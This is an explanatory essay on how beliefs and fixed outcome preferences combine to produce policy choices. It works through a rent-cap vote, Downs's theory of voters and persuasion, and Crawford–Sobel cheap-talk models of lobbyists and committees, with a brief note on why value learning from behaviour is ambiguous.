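# Fixed preferences, changing beliefs, and learning values from choices

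## What stays the same when a voter changes their mind about a policy?

People often change their minds about a policy after they learn what it does. Economists and political scientists usually explain this by separating what a person wants to happen from what the person believes the policy would do. On one long-standing account, only the beliefs change. The economist Anthony Downs built a theory of elections on this idea in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), in which rational voters care about the benefits they receive from government and not about policies as such. The distinction also matters when a legislator interprets election results or a computer program learns from its users, because inferring what people value from their choices requires deciding how much of each choice to attribute to wants and how much to beliefs.

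The separation between beliefs and preferences comes from a general picture of action in which a person acts to satisfy their preferences, given their beliefs. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) traces this picture back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Modern versions represent beliefs as probabilities and preferences as utilities, which are numbers that are higher the more the person wants something.

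Everyday talk about preferences blurs the difference between wanting a result and wanting a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry points out that nobody prefers coffee to tea per se. A consumer may prefer drinking coffee and a merchant may prefer stocking it, and these are different preferences with different reasons behind them. Likewise, whether someone would rather have a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to heat a room or build a shelter. They care about the result, and the wood is a means to it. Public measures, too, are mostly means to results that people care about.

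Three terms keep the parts separate. An *outcome preference* is a ranking, or a utility, over the results a person cares about, such as affordable housing. A *belief* is a probability that the person assigns to a possible outcome of a measure. A *policy preference* is a ranking of the measures themselves, and it follows from the other two by the rule of expected utility. For a measure a, the rule is:

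EU(a) = Σₓ p(x | a) · u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, meaning how much the person wants it, and p(x | a) is the probability the person gives to x if measure a goes ahead. The formula multiplies the two for each outcome the person thinks possible and adds up the results. The person prefers the measure with the higher total.

### A vote on a rent cap

Suppose a city votes on a rent cap, a legal limit on what landlords may charge. One voter cares about three possible outcomes, and she gives affordable housing a utility of 1, the status quo 0.5, and a housing shortage 0. Using 1 and 0 as the endpoints is a convention. Given those endpoints, 0.5 means that she would be indifferent between keeping the status quo for certain and tossing a coin between affordable housing and a shortage.

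She believes a rent cap has a 0.7 probability of making housing affordable and a 0.3 probability of causing a shortage by leading landlords to stop letting and builders to stop building. The expected utility of the cap is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Voting it down keeps the status quo, which is worth 0.5 to her, so she supports the cap.

Then she reads a study of rent caps in other cities, and it persuades her that the chance of affordable housing under the cap is only 0.3. The cap is now worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 to her, which is less than 0.5, so she opposes it. Her policy preference reversed because her probability estimate changed. Her utilities stayed the same, so she still wants affordable housing and dislikes a shortage exactly as much as before.

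Because the scale runs from 0 to 1, she supports the cap when her probability that it works is higher than the utility she gives the status quo. This assumes that the status quo will last if the cap is rejected, which is also a belief that new information can change. Suppose she learns that without a cap there is an even chance that the city slides into a shortage anyway. Rejecting the cap is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, so the cap, at 0.3, becomes the better option. She supports the cap again even though she thinks it will probably fail and her utilities haven't changed.

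The same information can also move people in opposite directions. Imagine a landlord whose flats lie outside the area of the cap and who would profit from a shortage inside it. He gives a shortage a utility of 1, affordable housing 0, and the status quo 0.5. If he starts with the voter's original beliefs, he opposes the cap because he sees only a 0.3 chance of a shortage. When he reads the same study and accepts it, that chance rises to 0.7 and he supports the cap. He and the voter have swapped sides without either changing what they want. They disagree about whether to have a cap both before and after the study, even though they share the same beliefs about its effects each time.

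The formula is harder to apply to people who care about the policy itself. Someone may oppose a rent cap because they think the state should not set prices, whatever happens to housing. A modeller can handle this by including the cap in the outcomes, so that "affordable housing with price controls" and "affordable housing without them" get separate utilities. That works, but part of this person's view of the cap is now a preference about outcomes, and studies of rents elsewhere will not change that part.

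### The same votes from a change of values

A change in what the first voter values could also explain her vote. Suppose she never reads the study, or reads it and doesn't believe it, so her probability that the cap works stays at 0.7. But she comes to value the status quo at 0.8, perhaps because she has grown attached to her neighbourhood as it is. The cap is still worth 0.7 to her, which is now less than the status quo, so she votes against the cap.

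Someone who saw only her votes couldn't tell the two stories apart, because in both she votes for the cap and then against it. A mixture of the two would also fit: her probability could have fallen to 0.6 while the utility of the status quo rose to 0.65. She votes against the cap whenever that utility is higher than the probability. More generally, many different combinations of values and beliefs can produce the same choices.

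The difference still matters because the two explanations can lead to different votes later. Suppose that next year's ballot offers a subsidy for builders, and that she expects it to bring affordable housing with probability 0.75 and a shortage otherwise. If the study changed only her beliefs about rent caps, she votes for the subsidy, because 0.75 is more than 0.5. If her values changed, she votes against it, because 0.75 is less than 0.8. If only her beliefs changed, a city council that saw her turn against the rent cap and concluded that she had lost interest in affordable housing would be badly wrong about what she wants from it. A campaigner who shows her that the study was flawed will win her back if her belief about the rent cap fell to 0.3, but not if it stayed at 0.7 and her values changed.

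The vote on the subsidy settles which story is true only if the observer already knows that the voter put the subsidy's chances at 0.75. If the observer has to guess that number too, the second vote is ambiguous in the same way as the first.

The example raises two questions. Do people's preferences about outcomes stay the same when their beliefs change, and could an observer find out? Even if every voter in the city had perfectly stable values, the votes alone would not show it.

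According to Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, standard rational choice theory assumes that people's preferences over options change only through Bayesian learning, when they revise their beliefs about probabilities in response to evidence. They accept that this view is elegant and parsimonious, but object that it leaves out changes that come from experience or from psychological shifts distinct from learning. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues make a related objection to most models of rational action. They argue that preferences can also change when unforeseen possibilities come to light, or without any measurable change in belief.

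Dietrich and List's 2012 paper gives a simple example of how such a change could happen. A person choosing among cakes knows throughout which ones are sweet and which are healthy. When she has both properties in mind, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When she has only sweetness in mind, she prefers the sweet one. Her ranking of the cakes changes even though she has learned nothing new about them. In the model, her underlying ranking of combinations of properties stays the same, and only the properties she attends to vary. The example shows that such a change is coherent, but not how often voters go through one.

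The observer may well be a machine. *Value learning* means trying to have an AI system work out what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, instead of having a programmer write it down. Its main method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to behave in ways that earn it as much numerical reward as possible. The inverse version starts from the behaviour and infers the *reward function*, which represents what the agent wants in numbers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that the method assumes the observed person acts approximately optimally, and that even then it cannot recover the exact reward function. Giles and Chan (2020) observe in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that standard techniques also tend to assume that a person's decision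 rule, their way of picking an action in a given situation, does not change over time. The rent-cap voter breaks that assumption in both stories, because she faced the same ballot twice and voted differently.

### What "fixed" can mean

People mean different things when they call preferences fixed, which causes some of the disagreement about whether preferences are fixed.

In the plainest sense, fixed preferences are constant over time. In the standard theory, as Dietrich and List describe it, a person never changes their "fundamental" preferences over fully specified outcomes, and at most changes their "derived" preferences over actions after learning more about where the actions lead. The fundamental preferences are outcome preferences, and the derived ones are policy preferences when the actions are public measures. The theory requires outcomes to be fully specified, and affordable housing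 is not. The voter presumably wants it for another reason, such as staying near her family, and she might want it less if she learned that all the new cheap housing would be built at the far edge of the city. That is a change of value if her preferences are measured over "affordable housing", but a change of belief if they are measured over "living near my family".

An apparent change in the voter's values can also be redescribed as a change in belief. If she came to value the status quo at 0.8 because she heard that her street was about to get a new school, then she learned something about the status quo, and a more detailed description of the outcomes would include it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes this point against inverse reinforcement learning. People often value one thing because they believe it leads to another thing they value, and a method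 that recovers only the total value someone places on an outcome loses the reason they value it. Whether someone's outcome preferences are constant therefore depends partly on how far the modeller traces the reasons for wanting an outcome. The rent-cap example traces them only as far as the state of housing in the city, so the claim that the voter's preferences stayed fixed is about her preferences over housing outcomes.

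"Fixed" can also mean unaffected by information, which is the meaning that matters to someone who gives people studies and watches how their opinions change. This differs from being constant over time, since a voter's wants might be unaffected by any study and still drift as she gets older. Or they might stay the same for twenty years only because she saw no news that would have changed them. Information can also change a preference without going through the expected-utility formula. A report of a fatal fire in a tower block may teach a voter nothing new about fire or what rent caps do, yet make her care far more about safe buildings. Her outcome preferences changed in response to the report, but she did not derive the new preference from an older one.

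Finally, a modeller may hold preferences fixed without making any claim about people's psychology. Economists have a particular reason to do this. They often judge an economic system by how well it gives people what they prefer, and if the system also shapes those preferences, the standard changes along with the system being judged. *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour* compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table's, and gives this problem as the reason economists have held so tenaciously to fixed preferences. The problem explains why the assumption is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

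A modeller who wants to keep preferences fixed can nearly always do so. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, describes how economists have responded to observations that seemed to contradict fixed preferences, mostly by adding arguments to people's utility functions, so that utility depends on more things. The same move works on the rent-cap voter. Suppose she bought a flat between the two votes. The modeller can now replace "the status quo" with two outcomes, "the status quo as a tenant", worth 0.5 to her, and "the status quo as an owner", worth 0.8. In this model she held both values all along, and only her circumstances have changed. With enough distinctions of this kind, any sequence of votes is compatible with fixed preferences, so the votes are not evidence for or against them. The redescription becomes informative when the modeller commits to it before looking at the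 votes, for instance by predicting that other tenants who buy their homes will also turn against rent caps.

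## What did Downs assume about voters' tastes and knowledge?

Downs held voters' tastes fixed so that he could predict what parties and persuaders would do. He wanted a theory of government like the theories economists already had of consumers and firms, which usually take what the consumer wants as given. Downs (1957) states the assumption most plainly in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, an article published the same year as his book.

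### How the voter compares parties

Voters in the theory choose between parties, and they judge each party by the *utility income* it would bring them, meaning the benefits they get from government over one election period. Police patrol their streets, inspectors check their water, and so on. Downs puts all of these benefits on a single scale. They can include the satisfaction of helping other people, so his voters need not be selfish. If party A is in office and party B is in opposition, a voter works out the *expected party differential* for the coming period, t+1:

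E(Uᴬₜ₊₁) − E(Uᴮₜ₊₁)

In Downs's model, a voter compares the utility income she expects from the incumbents with the utility income she expects from the opposition. She votes for the party from which she expects more, and abstains if the two are equal.

She can't observe either term, and a rational voter knows that no party does everything it promises. Her best evidence is what the government has just done, so she starts from the *current party differential*:

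Uᴬₜ − E(Uᴮₜ)

The first term is the utility income she received in the period now ending, and the second is her estimate of what the opposition would have given her in the same period. She then adjusts for any trend, for example by discounting the early blunders of a government that has since learned to govern well. If the parties' platforms and current policies look identical to her, the subtraction doesn't help her choose, so she rates the incumbents' record against what an ideal government would have done, compares that rating with her ratings of past governments, and votes for or against change in general.

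A voter can be wrong about both terms. Downs counts benefits that people receive without realising it, such as a government agency's inspection of their drinking water, which he suggests many citizens don't know about. Suppose a voter rates the incumbents at 60 and the opposition at 65, assuming that her water would be clean under either party. Then she learns that the opposition would have closed the inspection agency, which she thinks would have left her 10 worse off. Her estimate for the opposition falls to 55 and she switches to the incumbents, although she cares about clean water as much as before. Downs also allows for differences between the parties that are too small for a voter to notice. Better information about what is already happening to her can then lead her to vote when she would otherwise have been indifferent.

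### Persuasion with true facts

Downs first imagines a world where everybody knows what would benefit them most, what the government is doing, and what the other parties would do. In that world, each citizen's "political taste structure, which I assume to be fixed", leads directly to a decision about how to vote. Persuasion can't change a rational voter's mind, because it would have to change what she wants or what she believes, and her tastes are fixed and her knowledge is already perfect.

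Downs then drops the assumption that voters have perfect knowledge. Some voters become unsure which party they prefer, so they can be persuaded. Because their tastes are still fixed, persuasion can only change their beliefs. The theory is therefore not evidence that real campaigns don't change people's values, because it assumes fixed tastes.

Persuaders in the theory want to win votes for their cause, not to inform voters, so they pass on only the facts that favour their side. This can change votes even if every fact is true. Suppose a government's record has ten effects on a voter, four good and six bad, all equally important to her. If she knew all ten, she would vote against the government. A campaigner who shows her only the four good ones may win her vote.

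Downs argues that with perfect knowledge, a government that wants votes gives every citizen's preferences the same weight, because every citizen has one vote. Once facts can change votes, people who can afford to spread them influence more votes than their own, and it becomes irrational for the government to treat citizens equally. Lobbyists tell the government that the public wants their policy, and help make this true by telling the public that the policy is good. The governing party also needs money to persuade voters, and can raise it by selling policy favours. Downs attributes all of this to costly information and unequal wealth, not to irrationality or dishonesty.

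People select which facts to report even when they aren't trying to persuade anyone. Jensen, in *Anthony Downs and the Equilibrium Theory of Democracy*, quotes the book's claim that all reporting is biased because a reporter has to choose which facts to pass on. Citizens cope by choosing particular sources and relying on them systematically. But a voter who sees four good effects, and knows who is showing them to her, has reason to suspect there are other effects. In the article, Downs says that a rational government will discount what lobbyists tell it, but he doesn't work out how much a rational voter should discount what campaigners tell her. Later formal models of strategic advice address that problem.

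### Why voters stay ignorant

Downs argues that it usually isn't worth the voter's while to look for the six bad effects herself. She gets some political information free, through conversation or the car radio. She should look for more only as long as the expected gain outweighs the time, effort and money it takes, and that gain depends on the chance that her vote decides the election. Suppose the better party is worth £1,000 more to her than the other, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. Information that was certain to correct a mistaken vote would then be worth a tenth of a penny to her, which is too little to justify an evening reading the party manifestos.

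Downs thinks that for most people, any effort to learn more than they pick up for free is wasted. This is *rational ignorance*. Some people do have reason to be well informed, because they enjoy politics, expect a very close result, or want to influence other voters or the government. Most of the others might be better off if everyone were informed, since the government would then have to follow the policies that serve the majority. But each person would get that benefit whether or not she had informed herself, so she leaves the effort to others.

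According to Jensen, the journalist Walter Lippmann had already described the public as ignorant in the 1920s, but he blamed people's limited ability to follow complex public affairs, while Downs blamed the cost of information. In Downs's account, cheaper information should change some votes, and poorer citizens will tend to be less informed and less certain because they can least afford the cost.

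In a passage of the book that DBx (2017) reproduces on the blog Cafe Hayek, Downs concludes that the individual voter doesn't get enough information "to discover his true views", and that elections therefore fail to reflect the true consent of the governed. The phrase implies that a voter already has what this account would call an *informed preference*, the preference between policies or parties that she would have with fuller and more accurate information. That preference is well defined only if her tastes stay fixed while she learns. If reading about the parties also changed what she cared about, her final view might depend on what she happened to read first, and there would be no single true view to discover. The assumption of fixed tastes thus gives Downs a standard for saying that an ignorant electorate gets less than it wants.

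*Ideologies* save voters some of the time and effort of comparing parties. Downs defines an ideology as a verbal image of the good society and of the main policies for creating it. Comparing everything on which two parties differ would take far too long, but a voter who finds that a party's ideology is a good guide to its policies can compare ideologies and skip most of the policies. Parties supply ideologies because ideologies win votes. A party that suddenly abandoned its ideology would look unreliable, so it has a reason to act roughly in line with it.

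Voting by ideology can therefore be a way of forming beliefs. Two people with the same picture of the good society may support different parties because they disagree about which party's label can be trusted. If one of them leaves her party after deciding that its label no longer predicts its actions, her belief about the party has changed, but her picture of the good society may be the same.

### What Downs did not claim

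In the article, Downs places voters on a left–right scale from 0 to 100 and assumes that their distribution along it is fixed within any one society. He acknowledges in a footnote that the distribution may change even in the short run, but he holds it fixed to avoid discussing the historical, sociological and psychological causes of such changes. Later he says that the distribution is a variable in the long run. The parties on offer influence the preferences of new generations, he adds, so the number of parties helps to determine where voters stand.

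In the book, Downs similarly concedes that an individual's pursuit of a goal may change the goal. But he calls only the means people choose "rational", never their ends, so he must distinguish the two. He argues that without some separation of ends from means, all behaviour would become "disorganized and pointless". The ends in his model may be temporary, or may themselves be means to something further.

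The footnotes about the distribution are weaker evidence about individual tastes than they may seem. A distribution can shift because young voters replace old ones, without anybody changing their mind. Short-run shifts are harder to explain that way, so Downs presumably accepted that individual voters move too. But a voter may move along a left–right scale because she has learned something about what left-wing policies do. The footnotes don't establish how often an adult's preferences about outcomes change, and the model doesn't depend on it.

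Downs's definition of rationality also includes a stricter requirement that a person always make the same decision when faced with the same alternatives. Taken literally, this makes the rent-cap voter irrational, because she voted both ways on the same ballot. She meets this requirement only if learning what a rent cap does counts as a change in the alternatives she faces.

Downs distinguishes mistakes from irrationality by asking whether a person would correct her mistakes. A rational voter stops making a systematic mistake once she discovers it, provided she gains more than she loses by stopping. He admits that the test is often hypothetical, because people don't always discover their mistakes. Someone who keeps voting for a party that seems to serve her badly may be irrational or may only lack information. She may also want something the observer hasn't thought of, and Downs must rule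 that out before applying the test.

### What the assumption buys and what it leaves out

Downs takes the distribution of voters as given, which lets him predict where parties will go. If most voters are near the middle of the scale, with one party at 25 and the other at 75, both parties move towards 50. Each gains more votes in the centre than it loses at its own extreme, where some supporters stop voting. If voters form two large groups near the ends, moving to the centre loses more votes than it gains, so the parties move apart. If parties could also change voters' positions, Downs could not make either prediction just from where voters stand today.

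The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. The textbook chapter *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* cites evidence that parties usually gain votes by moving towards the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side. But surveys of manifestos show that parties keep distinct positions. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, argues that Downs, read carefully, gives a more nuanced account of why parties differ. Besides stable tastes, the prediction requires, among other things, that parties care only about votes and know where voters stand, so the parties' failure to converge doesn't show that voters' tastes are unstable.

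Downs also considers only economic and political goals, because if a modeller could credit people with any goal, every action would count as rational and the theory could explain any vote. He gives the example of a man who prefers party A but votes for party B because his wife has a tantrum whenever he doesn't. His vote may be sensible at home, but it counts as irrational in the model. The drawback of this restriction is that anyone who used the theory to infer the man's preference from his vote would wrongly conclude that he prefers B.

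*Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition* also notes that Downs derives voters' policy positions from "fixed conceptions of the good society" without explaining where these conceptions come from or why they should be fixed, and that psychologists, sociologists and historians have not solved the problem either. It then discusses the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy's argument that governing parties can shape the electorate. People who live in council houses or belong to trade unions are more likely to be on the left, so a right-wing government can move some voters to the right by selling the houses and weakening the unions.

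That is a good objection to assuming a fixed distribution of voters, but less clearly an objection to assuming fixed tastes. A tenant who buys her council house now gains from different policies, so her vote could change even if her idea of a good society doesn't. The difference hardly affects the prediction about parties, because the government has moved the voters either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what she values.

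Wohlgemuth (2002), in *Schumpeterian Political Economy and Downsian Public Choice*, makes a broader criticism by comparing Downs with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose work Downs said inspired his own. Both describe democracy as a competition for votes. For Schumpeter, politicians lead, and shaping what the electorate wants is an essential part of the process. Wohlgemuth argues that in models that follow Downs, politicians passively adapt to preferences that voters already have. This criticism describes Downs's left–right model well but is less fair to his account of persuasion, in which lobbyists and parties work hard to create favourable opinion.

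The two theories still differ over what the persuaders change. Schumpeter believed that in the best cases leaders present people with results they had never thought of and would not have approved in advance. Suppose the public opposes a reform, a government carries it out anyway, and most people then support it. Downs's assumptions imply that people learned the reform gives them more of what they always wanted, while on Schumpeter's view the government may have led them to want something new. Opinion polls from before and after the reform would show the same shift in either case.

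## How does advice from an interested party change the policy a legislator wants?

Downs did not say how much a listener should discount what a persuader tells her. Economists and political scientists later studied this with signalling games, in which an informed person sends a message or takes an action and an uninformed person responds. Jeffrey Banks wrote a book about them, *Signaling Games in Political Science* (1991). In the simplest versions, the listener's outcome preferences are fixed, as in Downs's theory, and both sides know them.

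Suppose a legislator is deciding how large a subsidy to give to builders. Call the subsidy p, and let t be the subsidy that would exactly end the housing shortage. The outcome is the policy minus this unknown state:

x = p − t

An outcome of 0 means the city has spent exactly enough, a positive number means it has spent too much, and a negative number means some of the shortage remains. The legislator doesn't know t, but a lobbyist for the builders does.

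Let x* be the outcome she wants. Her loss is (x − x*)², so missing by twice as much is four times as bad. After hearing a message m, her expected loss is:

(p − x* − E[t | m])² + Var(t | m)

E[t | m] is the value of t that she now expects, and Var(t | m) measures how uncertain she still is. Her choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when:

p = x* + E[t | m]

This is the expected-utility rule from the rent-cap example with a particular utility function. Here x* is the legislator's outcome preference, E[t | m] comes from her belief, and p is her policy preference.

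Suppose t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in units of £100 million. The legislator wants an outcome of 0. The lobbyist wants 0.1, because builders would like £10 million more than the city needs. This gap is his *bias*. Without advice, the legislator expects t to be 0.5, so she wants a subsidy of 0.5.

### Why the lobbyist can't just tell her the answer

The lobbyist's messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that he loses nothing by sending them and the legislator can't check them. Downs's campaigner, by contrast, could choose only among true facts.

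Suppose the legislator believed whatever number the adviser gave her. If the true need were 0.4 and he reported 0.4, she would set the subsidy at 0.4, which is 0.1 less than he wants, so he would report 0.5 instead. If she learned to subtract 0.1 from his reports, he would add 0.2. Full disclosure can't last, because whenever she can work out the exact need from his message, he does better by sending the message he would have sent if the need were 0.1 higher.

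He can still tell her something credible if he is vague enough. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", and says "low" when the need is below some cutoff c. She then expects a need of c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high", and sets the subsidy accordingly. For him to stick to the cutoff, he must be indifferent between the two subsidies when the need is exactly c. The subsidy he wants in that case is c + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between them:

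c + 0.1 = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

The solution is c = 0.3. She chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the need is 0.2, he wants a subsidy of 0.3 and prefers 0.15 to 0.65, so he says "low". If the need is 0.5, he wants 0.6 and says "high". He gains nothing by lying in either case. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither of them could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

His advice moves the subsidy she wants from 0.5 to either 0.15 or 0.65. The outcome she wants is 0 throughout.

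A third message would not work. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, that each interval in this case must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Two intervals can have lengths 0.3 and 0.7, but three would have lengths d, d + 0.4 and d + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 for any positive d. Another arrangement, such as one message for both very low and very high needs, would not work either. The greater the need, the larger the subsidy he wants, so the needs that lead him to seek a given subsidy always form a single interval.

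Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that communication takes this form under much more general assumptions. The informed side divides the range of possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true state. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

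Full disclosure is impossible because the lobbyist can exaggerate by a small amount. Suppose instead that the need can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If he tells the truth, the subsidy is 0.1 below what he wants, and if he claims the next number up, it is 0.15 above. He therefore tells the truth, and the legislator learns the need exactly. Wolitzky uses the same four states with a bias of 3/16 instead of 0.1. Exaggerating by one step then brings the subsidy closer to what the lobbyist wants, so he would not always tell the truth.

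### How good is the advice?

Advice reduces the legislator's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031 and the lobbyist's from 0.093 to 0.041. The lobbyist's loss would fall further, to 0.01, if he could credibly promise to report the exact need.

But the advice can also mislead her even when he doesn't lie. If the need is 0.4, he says "high" and she raises the subsidy from 0.5 to 0.65, though with full information she would have cut it to 0.4. For any need between 0.3 and 0.575, his message moves her further from the subsidy she would choose with full information. Her response is still rational, since "high" is usually a good guide to where the need lies. But anyone who assumed that her rational changes of mind always brought her closer to what she would want with all the facts would be wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

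There is also always an equilibrium in which the lobbyist talks at random and the legislator ignores him, since neither would gain by being the only one to change. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a later argument for it by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel. A lobbyist who knows that the need is 0 should be able to admit it, because nobody with an upward bias would pretend that the need was so low. If the legislator ignores him, she sets 0.5. He wants 0.1, so he would gain by admitting the need is 0 and getting 0, which is closer. In the two-message equilibrium she already sets 0.15 after "low", which suits him better than 0, so he has no reason to admit it. The argument therefore rules out the equilibrium in which she ignores him, provided that she would believe the admission.

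### Debates and committees

In a legislature, the people giving advice often vote too. Models of debate also usually treat legislators' preferences over consequences as fixed. If members want similar things and know it, each has a reason to share what she knows, because the others will use it as she would. When their aims differ, each has reason to doubt what the others say, as she would with a lobbyist.

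Austen-Smith and Riker (1987), in *Asymmetric Information and the Coherence of Legislation*, modelled legislators who can share private information in debate before bills are proposed. They found that at least some members had an incentive to conceal what they knew, so the final decision could fail to reflect the preferences of all the members. They later reported errors in the formal analysis and in the statement of the results, in a correction under the same title (1990), so the 1987 article is weak support for any precise claim about which legislators hide information. The incentive to conceal doesn't depend on their model, though, since the lobbyist with a bias of 0.1 also withholds the exact need.

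The effect of debate also depends on which speeches count as credible. When legislators speak before deciding what to propose, even a fairly weak credibility requirement can sharply limit how much they inform one another.

A legislator can sometimes learn more from several advisers than from one. Wolitzky gives a simple case in which two advisers both know the state and both would hate a certain policy. The legislator asks each for the truth and threatens to choose that policy if they disagree. Neither gains by lying if the other is truthful, so both tell the truth. Wolitzky notes that such a policy may not exist in practice. The legislator must also have some belief about the state that would make it sensible to carry out the threat.

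Legislatures also depend on committees to study bills, which raises the question of who will pay for the study. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, compared procedures under which the full chamber may or may not amend a committee's proposal. Put a committee in the lobbyist's place, with the same bias of 0.1. If the chamber can amend freely, the committee's proposal is only advice, and the best it can do is send one of two messages. Learning the need then reduces the committee's expected loss by 0.0525, so it won't study the bill if the work costs more than that. *Gilligan Krehbiel (1987)* (2011), a set of online notes on the paper, gives the general limit on the cost k:

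k < ((N² − 1)/N²) σ² − ((N² − 1)/3) x_c²

N is the number of messages, σ² is the variance of the state before anyone studies it, and x_c is the outcome the committee wants when the chamber wants 0. With N = 2, σ² = 1/12 and x_c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.0525.

Now suppose the chamber promises to pass the committee's bill unchanged. A committee that knows the need proposes a subsidy 0.1 above it. The chamber's loss is then always 0.01, compared with an average of 0.031 when it decides for itself after taking advice. The committee also has more reason to learn the need, because knowing it is now worth 0.083 to the committee. The chamber needs a rule to make the promise believable, because once the committee has proposed 0.5, everyone can work out that the need is 0.4, and the chamber would like to cut the subsidy to match.

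Real restrictions on amendments usually leave the chamber free to reject the bill, so the bargain is less generous to the committee than this one. But *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* concludes by the same logic that restrictive procedures can encourage committees to gather information, so a chamber often limits its own power to amend because doing so serves its interests. In the simple version, a chamber that wants an outcome of 0 passes bill after bill with an outcome of 0.1. An observer who inferred its values from those votes would conclude that it wanted to overspend.

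When one person listens and decides, informative advice can't make her worse off on average, because she could always ignore it. The same isn't true of a group. Schnakenberg's *The downsides of information transmission and voting* shows that an expert may get her way through cheap talk even when all or most voters would have expected to do better without any information.

Suppose a proposal would give two of three voters a gain of 1 each and the third a loss of 3, and each voter is equally likely to be the loser. Without advice, each voter expects to lose a third of a unit, so all three vote no. If an expert who wants the proposal to pass truthfully names the loser, the other two vote yes and it passes. This happens whoever the loser is, so she has no reason to lie. The voters' values stay fixed and everything she says is true, yet before she speaks, each voter would expect to do better if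 she kept quiet.

### Paying to be believed

Lobbyists also spend money on advertising, receptions and glossy reports. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2000), Austen-Smith and Banks added such spending to Crawford and Sobel's model by letting the informed side "burn" money, that is, visibly spend it in a way that benefits nobody. Burning a given amount costs the informed side the same whatever the true state is. They returned to the subject in *Costly signaling and cheap talk in models of political influence* (2002).

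The lobbyist's spending can reveal the need exactly if each claim costs him the right amount. Suppose he exaggerates the need by a small amount ε, and the legislator believes him. The subsidy rises by ε, and his loss falls from 0.1² to (0.1 − ε)², a gain of about 0.2ε. To remove the temptation, claiming ε more need must cost him an extra 0.2ε. So when the need is t, he burns 0.2t, which ranges from nothing at a need of 0 to 0.2 at a need of 1. The legislator infers t from what he spent and sets the subsidy at t.

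That is ideal for her, but it leaves him worse off than if he couldn't communicate at all. He burns 0.1 on average and still gets subsidies 0.1 smaller than he wants, so his expected loss is 0.11, compared with 0.093 without communication. Refusing to spend wouldn't help, because she would conclude that builders need nothing. If the need is 0.8, he loses 0.17 by spending, but he would lose 0.81 by not spending because she would set the subsidy at 0.

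In another equilibrium he combines talk and spending. He says "low" for free when the need is below 0.3, and burns money to reveal the exact figure when it is higher. The spending starts at 0.0525, the amount that makes him indifferent between the two methods when the need is 0.3.

In *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) corrected parts of Austen-Smith and Banks's analysis. They had claimed that exact revelation through spending could always be added at the top of the range without losing any of the cheap-talk messages. Kartik showed that their proof needs an extra condition. The subsidy example meets this condition, but when it fails, one message may have to be dropped. Full revelation through spending remains possible.

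Austen-Smith and Banks also gave an example in which words mattered only because the speaker could burn money, but Kartik found that the example was not an equilibrium. He proved that, except in borderline cases, talk can have influence alongside spending only if it could have influence without spending. For example, a lobbyist with a bias of 0.3 can't persuade this legislator with words alone. He can still reveal the need by spending, but once she has seen how much he spent, nothing he says will change her mind. Kartik also showed that when the lobbyist has very little money to burn, the possible results are close to those with talk alone.

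A legislator who changes her position after an expensive campaign may have learned from it rather than been bought. In this model, she receives none of the money and doesn't care about pleasing the lobbyist. She changes her mind because he would not have spent so much if the need were low.

### What the size of a change reveals

An observer might hope to learn what a legislator values from how far she moves after hearing advice. In this model, the change in the subsidy she wants is:

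(x* + E[t | m]) − (x* + E[t]) = E[t | m] − E[t]

The outcome the legislator wants cancels out of the change in her preferred policy. Her values still affect the change indirectly, because how much she can trust the lobbyist depends on the bias, which is the distance between their aims. Adding up the lengths of the intervals shows that N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1) times the bias is less than 1. The results below are for a legislator who wants an outcome of 0 and hears the most informative advice possible.

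| Lobbyist's bias | Messages | Subsidies she may choose | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.05, 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

Suppose four legislators have identical values, and a lobbyist with a different one of these biases advises each of them. The need is 0.8, and all four lobbyists know it. The legislators raise the subsidies they want by 0.23, 0.15, 0.05 and 0. The last legislator cares as much as the others about ending the shortage, but she has no reason to believe what her lobbyist tells her. Someone who ignored the lobbyists might wrongly conclude that she doesn't care.

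A lobbyist's advice can change a legislator's mind more when the lobbyist is more biased. With a bias of 0.1, hearing "low" lowers the subsidy she wants from 0.5 to 0.15. With a bias of 0.2, it lowers it to 0.05, because a lobbyist who wants large subsidies that strongly admits the need is low only when it is very low.

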